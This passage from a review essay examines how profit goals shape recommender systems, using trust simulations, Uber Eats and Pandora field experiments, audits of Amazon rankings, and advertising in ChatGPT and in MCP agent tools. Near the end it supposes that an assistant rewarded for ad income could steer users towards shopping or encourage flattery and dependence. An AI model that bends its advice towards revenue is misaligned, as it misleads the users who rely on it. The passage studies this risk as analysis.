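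A customer with α = 60 and β = 40 has a trust of 0.60. A film half a star above the threshold adds 0.25 to α, and trust rises to 0.601. A film one and a half stars below it adds 2.25 to β, nine times as much, and trust drops to 0.587. A customer who stops trusting the service also buys fewer films, and so has fewer good experiences that could restore trust.

The service ranks films by ω × predicted rating + (1 − ω) × profit. Dividing by ω turns this into the U + λR rule, with λ = (1 − ω)/ω. Ghanem and colleagues compared four values of ω and a strategy of recommending the most popular films to everyone. In some versions, customers also post a thumbs up or down about the service on social media. A customer's chance of buying then moves towards the average of their own trust and the share of positive posts, by at most 0.05 with "weak" social media and 0.5 with "strong" social media. The table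 shows total profit after 1,000 steps compared with the strategy that ignores profit.

| Strategy | ω | λ | No social media | Weak social media | Strong social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly user value | 0.9 | 0.11 | +20% | +20% | +20% |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 1 | +20% | +15% | +9% |
| Profit only | 0 | – | −26% | −8% | −17% |

The profit-only and balanced strategies earn the most at first, because each sale brings in more. As disappointments add up, customers buy less often and profit per step falls, most sharply under the profit-only strategy. Under the two strategies that favour users, trust rises to between 0.80 and 0.85, and profit per step eventually overtakes that of the others. A company that ran only the early part of this experiment would choose too high a revenue weight.

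Total profit can also hide a loss of trust over the full run. Without social media, the balanced strategy earns about as much as the one with ω = 0.9, although customers trust the service much less. A company that looked only at profit would have no reason to choose the strategy that is better for its customers. Ghanem and colleagues therefore advise companies to monitor how often people buy as well as total profit.

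The exact percentages deserve less weight than the ranking of the strategies. Ghanem and colleagues conclude that social media reinforces each strategy's effects. That fits the rise in the profit-only strategy's loss from 8% to 17% as social media gets stronger, but not the drop from 26% to 8% when weak social media is first added. They don't explain that drop, and they ran each setting only three times.

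### What follows from the trust rule

Profit-seeking backfires in this model because of how customers form trust, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on that rule. Profit is unrelated to taste, so films chosen purely for the customer earn 2.5 on average, or about 2.05 per step with trust at 0.82. The catalogue contains roughly 600 films that earn 4 or more, so a service that sells only those earns more unless trust falls below about one half.

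Under the rule, trust will eventually fall that far if customers keep buying. Films chosen for profit are random with respect to taste, so only about one in four clears the threshold, and those that miss it tend to fall short by more than the others exceed it. If a customer's predicted ratings follow a bell curve, and the small random error is left out, trust drifts towards 0.1.

If customers instead object only to films in the bottom quarter, trust drifts towards 0.9, by symmetry. The profit-only service then earns more than 3 per step, while a service that ignores profit can't average more than about 2.5. Profit-seeking doesn't backfire in this version, although customers still get randomly chosen films.

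Ghanem and colleagues also raised the threshold, to the top 15% and then the top 5% of films, but didn't lower it. With more demanding customers, trust fell faster and the strategy with ω = 0.9 beat the balanced one. The rule has some basis in earlier work, including a theory that satisfaction depends on whether a product meets expectations. But nobody fitted it to records of how customers behave, and Ghanem and colleagues say the model needs further validation. A company therefore can't use the model to find a safe revenue weight, and would have to measure trust in real customers instead.

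Two other assumptions make the model more reassuring than it should be. First, customers always find out how good a film was, so the service loses some trust with every bad recommendation, whereas bad advice in a real shop can go unnoticed. Second, the model defines a film's true value as the service's own prediction plus a random error. This definition makes ranking by predicted rating close to the best possible for users, and leaves almost no gap between the predicted rating and users' welfare.

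Some assumptions have the opposite effect. The simulated customers can't leave for a competitor. If they could, losing their trust would cost the company more. The simulated service also never changes its strategy, whereas a real company might put less weight on profit when sales fell. De Biasio and colleagues describe one such policy, which favours profitable items while trust is high and switches to the most relevant ones when trust drops below a set level. It would protect the company's income, but customers would still get worse recommendations whenever they trusted the service enough to accept them.

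Small modelling choices can reverse a simulation's answer to the same question. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate a simulation of whether recommenders make people's choices more alike. The original compared pairs of users whom the algorithm judged similar. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true preferences, an equally reasonable definition that changed one line in hundreds of lines of code. Under the original definition, every recommender made people more alike than an ideal one would, but when users were paired by true preferences, two common types of recommender made them less alike.

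Ghanem and colleagues published their code, so anyone can repeat this kind of check on the trust model. That is unusual, since De Biasio and colleagues found shared code for only 15 of the 135 papers.

Winecoff and colleagues argue that many simulations are best treated like laboratory experiments, which isolate one mechanism and show what it can do. On that reading, the trust model is good evidence that an early gain in profit can become a later loss when users remember disappointments, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in real shops.

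### When users can compare platforms

Competition between platforms might protect users better than trust in a single company does. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a market where a program acting for the user asks several platforms for recommendations and picks one. Platforms can exaggerate, for example by reporting a value of 0.8 for a product worth 0.6 to the user on a scale from 0 to 1. After each purchase, the program learns the product's true value, updates its estimate of how much that platform exaggerates, and subtracts this estimate from the platform's later reports. The outcome measure is the true value of what the user consumes, which is closer to welfare than accuracy or sales are.

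Without the correction, the model has an equilibrium in which every platform reports 1 for everything, so the reports carry no information and the program in effect picks at random. The correction helps, but each purchase reveals the honesty of only one platform.

Suppose there are 20 platforms. The user's original platform always offers something worth 0.5, one other offers something worth 1, and the remaining 18 offer nothing of value. All of them report 1. Zheng and colleagues prove a result that implies the user's first ten purchases will be worth at most 0.15 each on average, compared with 0.5 for staying with the original platform. The program may find the best platform early, but it keeps trying the others because it hasn't yet found that their reports are exaggerated.

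In simulations with entirely synthetic data, users with the correction did better on average by the end of the run than on their original platform. In simulations based on Amazon data, the correction reduced the effect of exaggeration, but users still did worse than if they had stayed.

This model also builds in an assumption about how trust works, and it favors the user's program by letting it learn the exact value of everything the user buys. The platforms gain more when the chosen product is worth more to the user, and the model leaves out profit margins. A platform that earned three times as much on one pair of headphones as on others would have an extra reason to exaggerate about that pair.

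## Field experiments on deployed recommenders

Experiments on real customers avoid the weakest part of these simulations, which is their assumptions about how people react. If the two groups in an A/B test are large enough, they are alike in almost everything except the version they get, so a difference in their behavior that is too big to be chance comes from the recommender. Few companies publish such experiments when profit is one of the goals, and those that do tend to report percentages rather than the underlying amounts of money.

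### Profit margins in an e-mail newsletter

Panniello, Hill and Gorgoglione (2016), in *The impact of profit incentives on the relevance of online recommendations*, tested recommendations in e-mail newsletters to customers. They found that balancing relevance with profit increased purchasing and did not affect trust. Researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that a recommender can earn more without losing customers' trust.

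Panniello, Gorgoglione and colleagues (2014) describe what appears to be the same experiment in an unpublished manuscript, *Incorporating Profit Margins into Recommender Systems*. They compared the profit-based recommender with a content-based one, which suggests items similar to those a person already likes. They measured trust by surveying the participants afterwards and found no significant difference.

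That finding is compatible with some loss of trust. How large a loss the survey could have missed depends on how many people answered it, and the abstracts of both papers omit the sample size and the margin of error. With 100 respondents in each group, for example, a typical survey would miss a drop of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale more than half the time. Without the actual sample size and margin of error, the result is weak support for the claim that profit-based ranking does not reduce trust at all.

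The two abstracts also differ on purchases, which stayed level in the 2014 version and rose in the 2016 version. Profit rose in both. The two results would mean different things for users. If the headphone shop sells the same number of pairs and earns more, it has probably moved some commuters to higher-margin pairs. If it sells more pairs, some of the extra profit may come from people who would otherwise have found nothing they liked.

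The manuscript also reports that trust was higher where recommendations were more accurate and more diverse. The profit-based recommender may have kept customers' trust because it stayed fairly accurate, and one that weighted profit more heavily might not have kept it. Jannach and Adomavicius cautiously write that the experiment's profit-seeking recommendations did not "immediately" reduce trust. Their caution fits the simulations by Ghanem and colleagues, in which the profit-only strategy did well until disappointments added up.

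### Four goals on the Uber Eats homepage

Wang, Tao and Zhang (2024) ran a much larger experiment at Uber Eats, a food delivery app. In *Recommending for a Multi-Sided Marketplace*, they tested a new ranking system on 2% of the app's customers worldwide for 28 days in June 2019, with millions of people in each group. All three worked for Uber at the time.

The old system ranked restaurants by the chance that the customer would order. The new one gives each restaurant the score

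c + λ_r·c·r + λ_b·c·b + λ_e·e

where c is the chance of an order, r is the chance that a customer who orders will order again within 14 days, and b is the expected value of the basket. The last term, e, is high for restaurants that the system has rarely shown and so knows little about. Uber Eats keeps a fixed share of what customers pay, so b is a revenue term.

Wang and colleagues settled on weights of 0.6 for r, 0.002 for b and 1.3 for e. The weight of 0.002 gives basket value little influence on the ranking. If two restaurants have typical baskets of $20 and $30, equal values of e, and a 50% chance of a repeat order each, the more expensive one ranks first only if the customer is at most 1.5% less likely to order from it. With a weight of 0.1, it would rank first even if the customer were 23% less likely to order from it. After putting all the terms on a common scale, Wang and colleagues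 find that basket value counts for about a hundredth as much as the chance of an order.

The experiment also tested a new way of ranking the Uber Eats homepage, which mixes single restaurants with scrolling rows such as "National Brands". The old system ranked restaurants and rows separately. The new one estimates how far people scroll along a row, which lets it compare a whole row with a single restaurant. Some customers got only the new goals, some only the new way of ranking rows, and some both. The table shows the changes from the old system, with a dash where the paper reports no significant change.

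| | New goals | New row ranking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that end in an order | – | +1.5% | +0.5% |
| Value of each basket | +0.5% | – | +0.5% |
| Customers ordering again within 14 days | +0.7% | – | +0.7% |
| How far down the page people order | – | −5.7% | −3.2% |
| Visits in which people use search | – | −0.9% | −0.8% |
| Weekly revenue | +$1.3 million | +$1.1 million | +$1.5 million |

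Of the $1.5 million a week, $1.1 million came from the new row ranking alone, whose only goal was to help people find something to order. Adding the business goals brought in the other $0.4 million, but it also removed two thirds of the improvement in orders per visit and made people look further down the page.

Wang and colleagues say the full system improved on the old one "at no cost to any objectives". That is true of the metrics they tracked, but the old system is an easy baseline. Customers would have found a meal more easily with the row ranking alone than with the full system. The revenue term probably isn't the main reason for this difference, because the term for little-known restaurants weighs roughly seventy times as much on the common scale. Still, a company can add a goal that hurts users and an improvement that helps them in the same release, and users will look better off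 overall.

When Wang and colleagues added basket value as the only new goal, baskets grew by 0.5% and nothing else changed significantly. The experiment was large enough to detect a relative fall of 0.15% in orders per visit, and the company was willing to accept a smaller fall in return for substantial gains elsewhere. A single fall that small hardly matters, but ten releases could each lower orders by 0.14% and still pass their tests. Together they would lower orders by about 1.4%, almost as much as the gain from the new row ranking.

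### Raising the revenue weight

Uber Eats also tried other weights on basket value, which makes this a rare live test of the theory. Wang and colleagues had first replayed past visits in which the app ranked restaurants at random. In the replay, orders hardly fell at low weights and fell faster at higher ones, as the theory predicts for a system that starts near the best ranking for orders.

With live customers, a weight of 0.01 raised the average basket value by 2.2% and lowered orders per visit by 0.8%, compared with no weight. Together, these changes work out to about 1.4% more spending per visit. A manager who looked only at that month's spending would have preferred 0.01 to the 0.002 that the company chose, even though more customers left without ordering.

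With the revenue term weighted at 0.1, basket value fell by 0.4%, although the replay had predicted a large increase. People used search 2.1% more and scrolled 3.8% further before ordering, and the share of new customers who came back fell by 2.7%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the homepage had filled with restaurants many people couldn't afford. In their account, regular customers knew there were cheaper ones and looked for them, while new customers concluded that the app was too expensive. This explanation fits the data, but nobody asked the customers for their reasons. The replay missed the effect because random rankings almost never produce a page that shows only expensive restaurants.

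Orders per visit were about the same at the extreme weight of 0.1 as with no weight. A company that used orders as its only check on harm would have seen a problem at 0.01 and none at 0.1. The harm appeared in searching, scrolling and the behaviour of newcomers. Regulars could avoid much of it because the app let them browse for themselves. Someone who relies on a conversational recommender to describe what is available is more like a newcomer than a regular.

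The experiment measured users' orders, repeat orders, scrolling and searching. These give some indication of convenience, but they don't record whether the food was good or whether a customer who spent $2 more got a better dinner. Repeat orders come closest to measuring whether customers liked the meal, but the ranking score already rewards them, so they are not an independent check on the system.

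### Company data without live customers

*MS-Bridge*, by Unger, Li and colleagues, uses two datasets from Spotify, one from Last.fm and one from Alibaba to test a recommender that serves both listeners and artists. Although the data come from real platforms, the study is not a field experiment. Its measure of success builds on Nash social welfare, which multiplies the two sides' benefits instead of adding them. If one playlist gives listeners 0.9 and artists 0.1, and another gives each side 0.5, the sums are equal but the products are 0.09 and 0.25. The second playlist scores higher because neither side gets very little.

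Unger and colleagues report better results for both listeners and artists in past listening data. They then simulate repeated use and find that most users are better off and that the gains grow over time. These are predictions about listeners who never heard the recommendations, and a minority may be worse off. The study is also more relevant to dividing attention between listeners and artists than to a platform that favours its own profit.

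A test on Expedia hotel searches is closer to that question because it uses the commissions hotels actually pay. Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe two ways of including commission in the ranking. Both raised commission by 16.7% compared with ranking by relevance alone. The first, which Expedia had tuned through many A/B tests, lowered accuracy by 8.7%. The second, which learned a new order that stayed as close as possible to the relevance ranking, lowered it by 5.9%.

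So better engineering can reduce what users lose for the same commission. The trade-off was also much worse than in the simulation with randomly assigned film profits, where profit rose by 50% with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two tests measure accuracy differently, but it supports the suspicion that random profits make the trade-off look too easy. Accuracy here again means agreement with what people clicked and booked.

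### Twenty-one months of extra advertising

A four-week experiment can only detect harm that appears within four weeks. The best public evidence on how much longer users may take to react comes from Pandora, an internet radio service that plays ads between songs. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners and kept each person in the same group for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. The songs stayed the same, so the experiment didn't test steering, but the number of ads works much like a revenue weight because the company can raise it to earn more from each hour of listening.

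Nine groups, each with 1% of Pandora's listeners, got three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. A control group of 10% kept the existing schedule. People heard fewer ads than planned because Pandora couldn't always find a suitable advertiser and the changes applied only to its mobile app. The lightest group heard 2.7 ads an hour, the control group 3.6 and the heaviest group 5.0.

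Goli and colleagues estimated the effect for each month as if the experiment had ended that month. The table shows the change in listening for every 1% increase in ads.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of listening | about −0.02% | −0.070% |
| Days with any listening | about −0.025% | −0.076% |

The effect of ads on listening roughly tripled, and it stopped growing only after 12 to 15 months. The group given the most ads heard 38% more of them than the control group. The early estimate implies that this would reduce listening by about 0.8%, but by the final month the group was listening 2.9% less.

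Goli and colleagues offer two reasons for the delay. People may take a while to notice one or two extra ads an hour, and listening to the radio is a habit that fades slowly. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

About 18% of the lost listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. Another 42% came from people using it on fewer days, and 40% from people who didn't use it at all in the final month. A company that looked only at individual sessions would have missed most of the loss. Ratings at the end of a conversation have a similar problem, because people who have stopped using an assistant don't rate it.

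### Why delayed harm may not stop the company

The Pandora figures suggest that extra ads can look profitable to a company even in a longer experiment. The group with the heaviest ad load heard 38% more ads an hour and listened for 2.9% fewer hours, so it still heard about 34% more ads in total. Listening would have had to fall by about 28% to cancel the increase.

This calculation is rough, because the listening figure includes people who paid for an ad-free version, and Pandora might struggle to sell so many extra slots at the same price if it gave everyone the heaviest ad load. Under their agreement with Pandora, Goli and colleagues don't discuss what the company should do. But the calculation shows that a short test can underestimate how much users dislike a change, and that even a company that knows the full effect may still find the change profitable.

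Some of the annoyance brought in money, because listeners who heard more ads were more likely to pay $4.99 a month for the ad-free version. Measured by revenue alone, a listener who pays to escape the ads looks like a success. In Ji and colleagues' theory, a company also earns more from premium customers when its plans with ads get worse.

*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, while the effect on listening again took more than a year. A six-month test would therefore include the whole gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening. Goli and colleagues note that many experiments in the industry last only days or weeks.

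Sometimes the delayed reaction reduces the revenue itself. Goli and colleagues cite a study of search ads by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who worked at Google. Users who saw more ads learned to ignore ads and became less likely to click on them over time. Early clicks would therefore overstate what the extra ads were worth, so in this case the company has a direct financial reason to wait for later figures.

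Other experiments that Goli and colleagues review found no sign that ads reduced use. When a restaurant search site reduced its ads slightly, use did not change. When a search engine made its ads more prominent, people used it more, perhaps because the ads contained useful information. So it would be wrong to assume that every revenue term does damage that a longer test would uncover.

Sponsored listings in search results are the closest case to a sponsored recommendation. They took sales from ordinary listings and reduced total purchases, but the platform still made more money because advertisers paid it more than it lost in commissions. If each lost purchase would have benefited the buyer, users were worse off and the platform had no financial reason to reverse the loss.

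The delay seen at Pandora may be longer or shorter for recommendations, depending on how users find out that something is wrong. Pandora's listeners could hear the ads and still took a year to adjust fully. Users might take longer to react to steering, or never react, if they don't know which items the system passed over. But a commuter whose new headphones hurt finds out the same day, so a recommender that causes obvious disappointments could lose users much faster than Pandora did.

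### What a purchase or a return visit leaves out

Random assignment settles whether a change caused a difference in behaviour, and estimates from ordinary usage data can be badly wrong about that. Goli and colleagues also estimated the effect of ads without using the random groups. Those estimates exaggerated the fall in listening. They also implied that more ads would lead to fewer subscriptions, when the experiment found that they led to more. The estimates were wrong because people who hear many ads differ in other ways from people who hear few. For example, advertisers pay to reach people of particular ages in particular cities, and those people may listen less anyway.

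A field experiment's result applies only to the versions the company chose to compare. Pandora's experiment had no ad-free group, so it measures only the effect of slightly more or fewer ads. The straight line that Goli and colleagues fit to the results implies that people who heard no ads would listen about 7.6% more than the control group, but zero ads is well outside the range they tested. Similarly, an experiment that compares two assistants can't detect a bias that both share.

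A small experiment can also miss how sellers would respond. Only 2% of Uber Eats customers saw a different homepage, so restaurants had little reason to change their menus. If the company gave everyone a ranking that favoured large baskets, restaurants might raise prices or push bigger meals, and users could lose in ways the experiment could not measure.

Return visits are a better signal of good recommendations for products people use or buy often. A Pandora listener can decide every day whether to come back, and a hungry Uber Eats customer may order twice in a week. But a commuter who buys headphones has no reason to buy another pair within 14 days, whether or not the first pair was the right choice. For anything people buy once every few years, an experiment that counts returning customers could run for months and still provide very little evidence about whether the advice was good.

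Randomizing prices can bring an experiment somewhat closer to measuring welfare. *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, by Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, uses an experiment involving more than 600,000 households over half a year, in which a video-on-demand company randomly varied film prices and the slots in which it recommended films. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 households rent a film at $3, and 60 of every 1,000 rent it at $4. The groups are comparable, so about 60 of the first 100 would have been willing to pay at least $1 more than they did. Economists call the difference between what people would pay and what they do pay consumer surplus.

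Zhang and colleagues used these demand estimates to simulate recommenders that maximise either the company's profit or consumer surplus. Wang and colleagues cite the study as showing that maximising profit can hurt consumer surplus. Consumer surplus can fall even when people keep renting films, so measuring it can reveal a loss that a count of sales would miss. But the measure is based on what households were willing to pay before they watched the film. If a recommender made a bad film sound good, households would be willing to pay more for it, and the measure would wrongly count that increase as a benefit to them.

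## Audits of live marketplaces and assistants

Researchers ran the Uber Eats and Pandora experiments as company employees or with the company's agreement. Outsiders rarely get that access. Without it, they can't see the ranking score or assign users to groups, so they search as a customer would, record the results and try to work out what the system favours.

### Is the favoured item simply better?

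Suppose an outsider notices that the headphone shop usually lists its own brand first. The shop may be pushing the products that earn it the most. Or its headphones may be good value, in which case a ranking designed only for users would also list them first.

Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel (2023), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, compare two ways of telling these explanations apart. One is to check whether the shop's brand ranks higher than other headphones with the same price, rating and number of reviews. This test is limited because an outsider can't observe everything that might affect the ranking. For example, the shop knows which pairs customers send back, and may rank its own brand higher because fewer of them are returned.

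The other test uses outcomes. If the shop holds its own brand to a lower standard, its pairs should sell less often than other brands' pairs shown in the same position. Suppose other brands in third place sell to 4% of the people who see them, and the shop's brand sells to 3%. A shop that ranked purely by expected sales would have moved its own pair down. This test doesn't need a list of product features, because buyers have already taken those features into account.

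However, buyers only consider what they notice. A pair that looks comfortable but hurts after an hour can sell well, so the shop could promote it heavily and still pass the test. The test can also raise a false alarm, for instance if the shop gives a good position to a specialist pair that few people buy but those few love.

To measure how much bias harms users, a researcher who has detected it must also estimate how much a high position itself adds to sales, then re-rank the products without the bias and calculate the change in consumer surplus. A clearly biased shop can harm its users very little if the products it demotes are only slightly better than its own.

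### Amazon's search results

Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay (2023) applied the like-for-like test in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, the products shown and their positions. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than products with similar observable characteristics. This boost was 30% to 60% as large as the boost for sponsored products.

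The comparison with sponsored products gives a sense of scale because sellers pay for that boost. But Amazon may have data on its own brands that the extension couldn't record, such as how often people return them or buy them again. The result is good evidence that Amazon gave its brands more prominence than the information visible to shoppers would explain, but much weaker evidence that shoppers ended up with worse products.

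In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. Their complaint alleges that Amazon fills its search results with paid ads, including ones it knows are irrelevant to the search, and that staff called these ads "defects". It also alleges that Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told executives to accept more defects because the advertising income outweighed the harm to the shopping experience.

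These are allegations, and Amazon denies breaking the law. It says the practices the FTC is challenging have given customers more choice, lower prices and faster delivery. In 2024 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed, and the court later set a trial for February 2027.

The trade the FTC alleges would make commercial sense. In the experiment on sponsored listings that Goli and colleagues review, ads reduced total purchases but the platform still earned more. An outsider can count irrelevant ads but can't tell from the count whether the company chose to show them or its matching works badly. The FTC's allegation rests on internal documents that it, unlike an ordinary auditor, had the power to demand.

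### Advertising in ChatGPT

The same questions now apply to assistants, and ChatGPT is the best-documented case. OpenAI began testing ads there in the United States on 9 February 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). In August, it reported that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By late October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

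ChatGPT shows ads to adults on its Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. It doesn't show them on more expensive personal plans, on business plans, or to accounts that OpenAI knows or predicts belong to someone under 18. OpenAI's rules also keep ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. Free users can turn ads off, but then get fewer messages a day. The test originally covered only logged-in users, but AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* reports that logged-out users have begun to see ads too. O'Sullivan's *ChatGPT free for everyone but with advertising* (2026) reports that in Europe, OpenAI at first chooses ads based only on the conversation and needs consent to use other personal signals.

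The ad sits below the reply and has a label, the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and a picture. In October OpenAI also announced a US test of picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that these ads will also be labeled and kept separate from the user's image.

An auction decides which ad appears. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes it as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price", and suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. The page doesn't give the formula, but a standard auction of this kind would score each ad by multiplying its bid by its relevance. Suppose the maker of the more expensive headphones bids $5 a click and has a relevance of 0.5 to the commuter's conversation, while the maker of the plain pair bids $3 and has a relevance of 0.9.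 Their scores are 2.5 and 2.7, so the plain pair wins. Its maker pays $2.78 a click, just enough to match the other score. Relevance stands in for user value here, although it measures fit with the conversation, not the quality of the headphones.

How often people see an ad in ChatGPT depends heavily on what they ask. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reports the marketing firm Evertune's analysis of over 400,000 responses. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports a test of 50,000 prompts in 20 categories by the search marketing firm SE Ranking. cloro's *ChatGPT Ads Penetration Study* gives a much higher rate for its own US sample and a lower average from another firm, Adthena.

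| Measurement | What it covers | Share with an ad |
|---|---|---|
| Adthena, quoted by cloro | Platform average | about 3.3% |
| Evertune, reported by Robinson | 12 categories of prompts | about 13% |
| SE Ranking, reported by Kitson | Commercial queries | 25–30% |
| cloro | US sample weighted towards commercial queries | 51% |

These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the firms chose different prompts and measured at different times while OpenAI was expanding the programme. Within Evertune's sample alone, the rate ranged from 6.7% for games to 17.8% for home and garden. Adthena found ads on only 0.45% of healthcare queries, which fits OpenAI's rule about health. All four firms sell services to marketers, and nobody outside OpenAI has a representative sample of what people ask.

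SE Ranking also judged 14% of the ads a poor match for the conversation. The Amazon allegation also concerns irrelevant ads, but in search results, where they can push relevant products down the page. An irrelevant ad below a finished answer wastes some of the user's attention but doesn't change the recommendation.

### An audit with 91 invented users

Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss who sees ads on ChatGPT in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a piece for the Brookings Institution. It draws on *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an academic study they wrote with Ro Encarnación. The study is a sock puppet audit, in which researchers create accounts for invented people and compare what each one receives. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* summarises the results.

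The team set up 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood demographics. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or just under three ads per hundred conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answer text, and most promoted an advertiser in general rather than a particular product.

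Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98. If that held across the whole income range, an account from a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would have had less than half the odds. The researchers found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

The audit did not establish why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted particular groups, or the system may have valued those groups differently. The accounts may also have had different kinds of conversations, a problem similar to the one with Amazon's own brands. Accounts with more conversations about shopping would attract more ads even if the system ignored income. The finding is about who receives ads and provides little evidence on whether anyone received worse advice.

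### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its principles before the test began, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The most relevant one is "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The company says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. According to a help page that Qiu and Mei cite, the promise about ads also covers product listings, and advertisers can't pay to be included in them.

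Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has promised not to show ads. Qiu and Mei report that, as of May 2026, its position ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on responses, and product placements that the user didn't ask for.

Critics doubt that promises like OpenAI's will last. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, dfewer argues that advertisers become a second, richer customer, and that developers will then start to serve advertisers' needs instead of users'. In March 2026, however, OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that people rarely dismissed the ads. It gave no figures, and its test had run for just over six weeks, whereas at Pandora the effect of extra ads on listening kept growing for 12 to 15 months.

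### What an outside audit could confirm

Placement and labels are easy to check, and the sock puppet audit supports OpenAI's account of where ads appear. AI Beat (2026) summarises a technical analysis of the data ChatGPT sends to the browser, which found that ads arrive as separate objects in the same stream as the answer text. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction. The conversation therefore influences the ad, while OpenAI's promise is that ads won't influence the answers.

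An outsider could test part of that promise because users on the Free plan can turn ads off. An auditor could ask for headphone advice from many accounts, half with ads on and half with ads off, and count how often the answers recommend a brand that advertises. If that brand normally appears in 20% of answers, the auditor would need about 6,500 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%. The sock puppet audit was almost ten times that size in total.

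That test would catch influence that depends on whether the account sees ads, but not influence that OpenAI had trained into the model itself, because both groups would get it. To look for trained-in influence, an auditor could record how often ChatGPT recommends each of thousands of brands before and after some of them start to advertise. Suppose a headphone brand rises from 20% of answers to 26% after its first ad campaign, while similar brands that don't advertise rise from 20% to 24%. The extra two points might come from advertising, but companies often advertise when they launch something, so the model may have found better reviews or a better product.

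*OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check whether a company has subtly adjusted its assistant's answers to favour a product unless they can see the training data or the fine-tuning process. It calls for regular independent audits and for strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model with users' interests. A single user sees only a few answers and has nothing to compare them with, but a large audit could probably detect a strong preference for particular advertisers. A weak preference spread over thousands of brands would be much harder to find without access to the model.

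An audit that only counted brand names would miss commercial influence that doesn't favour any brand. If advertising income entered ChatGPT's training reward, the model could learn to favour answers that attract ads, the same risk as in Xu and colleagues' design. It might suggest new headphones for sore ears more readily than a rest, because a shopping conversation attracts ads and a health conversation doesn't. Nothing public shows that OpenAI trains ChatGPT this way, and doing so would contradict the company's promise.

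Keeping ads out of answers therefore removes one way for revenue to influence them, but another remains because ad income grows with the number of messages people send. At Evertune's rate of 13%, a hundred extra responses carry about 13 extra ads. Suppose OpenAI compares two versions of ChatGPT, and one ends more of its replies with an inviting question. If that version leads Free users to send 10% more messages, ad income from them rises by roughly 10%, even though advertisers had no influence on the replies.

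OpenAI's promise about time spent doesn't cover return visits, messages sent or upgrades to paid plans. An outsider can count how many of the assistant's replies end with a question, but can't tell whether OpenAI chose that version of the assistant because the questions help people or because they keep people chatting. Only someone inside the company, or an auditor with access to its records, can check the training rewards and release metrics to find out.

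Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads is easier to disprove, since one sponsored link would be enough. The promise also means that extra messages bring in no ad income, and when a subscriber pays a flat fee, those messages use more of the company's computing power. But Anthropic still earns more when subscribers renew or move to a larger plan, so it has a reason to reward Claude for whatever brings people back. Even without ads, that will sometimes be good advice and may sometimes be flattery or dependence.

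### Ads in the tools that agents call

An assistant can also pass on advertising that its own company did not sell. AI agents call outside tools, such as a shop's product search, and read the results. Many of these tools connect to assistants through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If a tool's results include a paid item, the ad is part of the material the model uses to write its answer, whereas ChatGPT's ads appear below an answer that is already written.

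Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, measured how common this is. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 addresses of MCP servers, the programs that offer such tools, and 101,363 returned an open list of what was available. They then sent test queries to tools that only look things up. They found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that returned a list, and 226 of these returned ads when queried.

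So ads are rare in these tools, at least for now. The figure is a lower bound, because almost 160,000 other servers required a login. It also counts every server equally, though a few popular shopping tools with ads could matter more than thousands of tools that nobody uses.

When ads did appear, the labels were poor. Pouryousef and colleagues checked 6,499 ads for five kinds of information.

| What the ad told the agent | Share of ads |
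|---|---|
| The name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| That the item was sponsored | 9.3% |
| That the item was separate from ordinary results | 6.5% |
| Why the tool had selected it | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

About 65% of the links also hid their destination, mostly by going through an address owned by the tool's operator. Ad blockers would help little, since the main public blocklist matched only 4.5% of the links.

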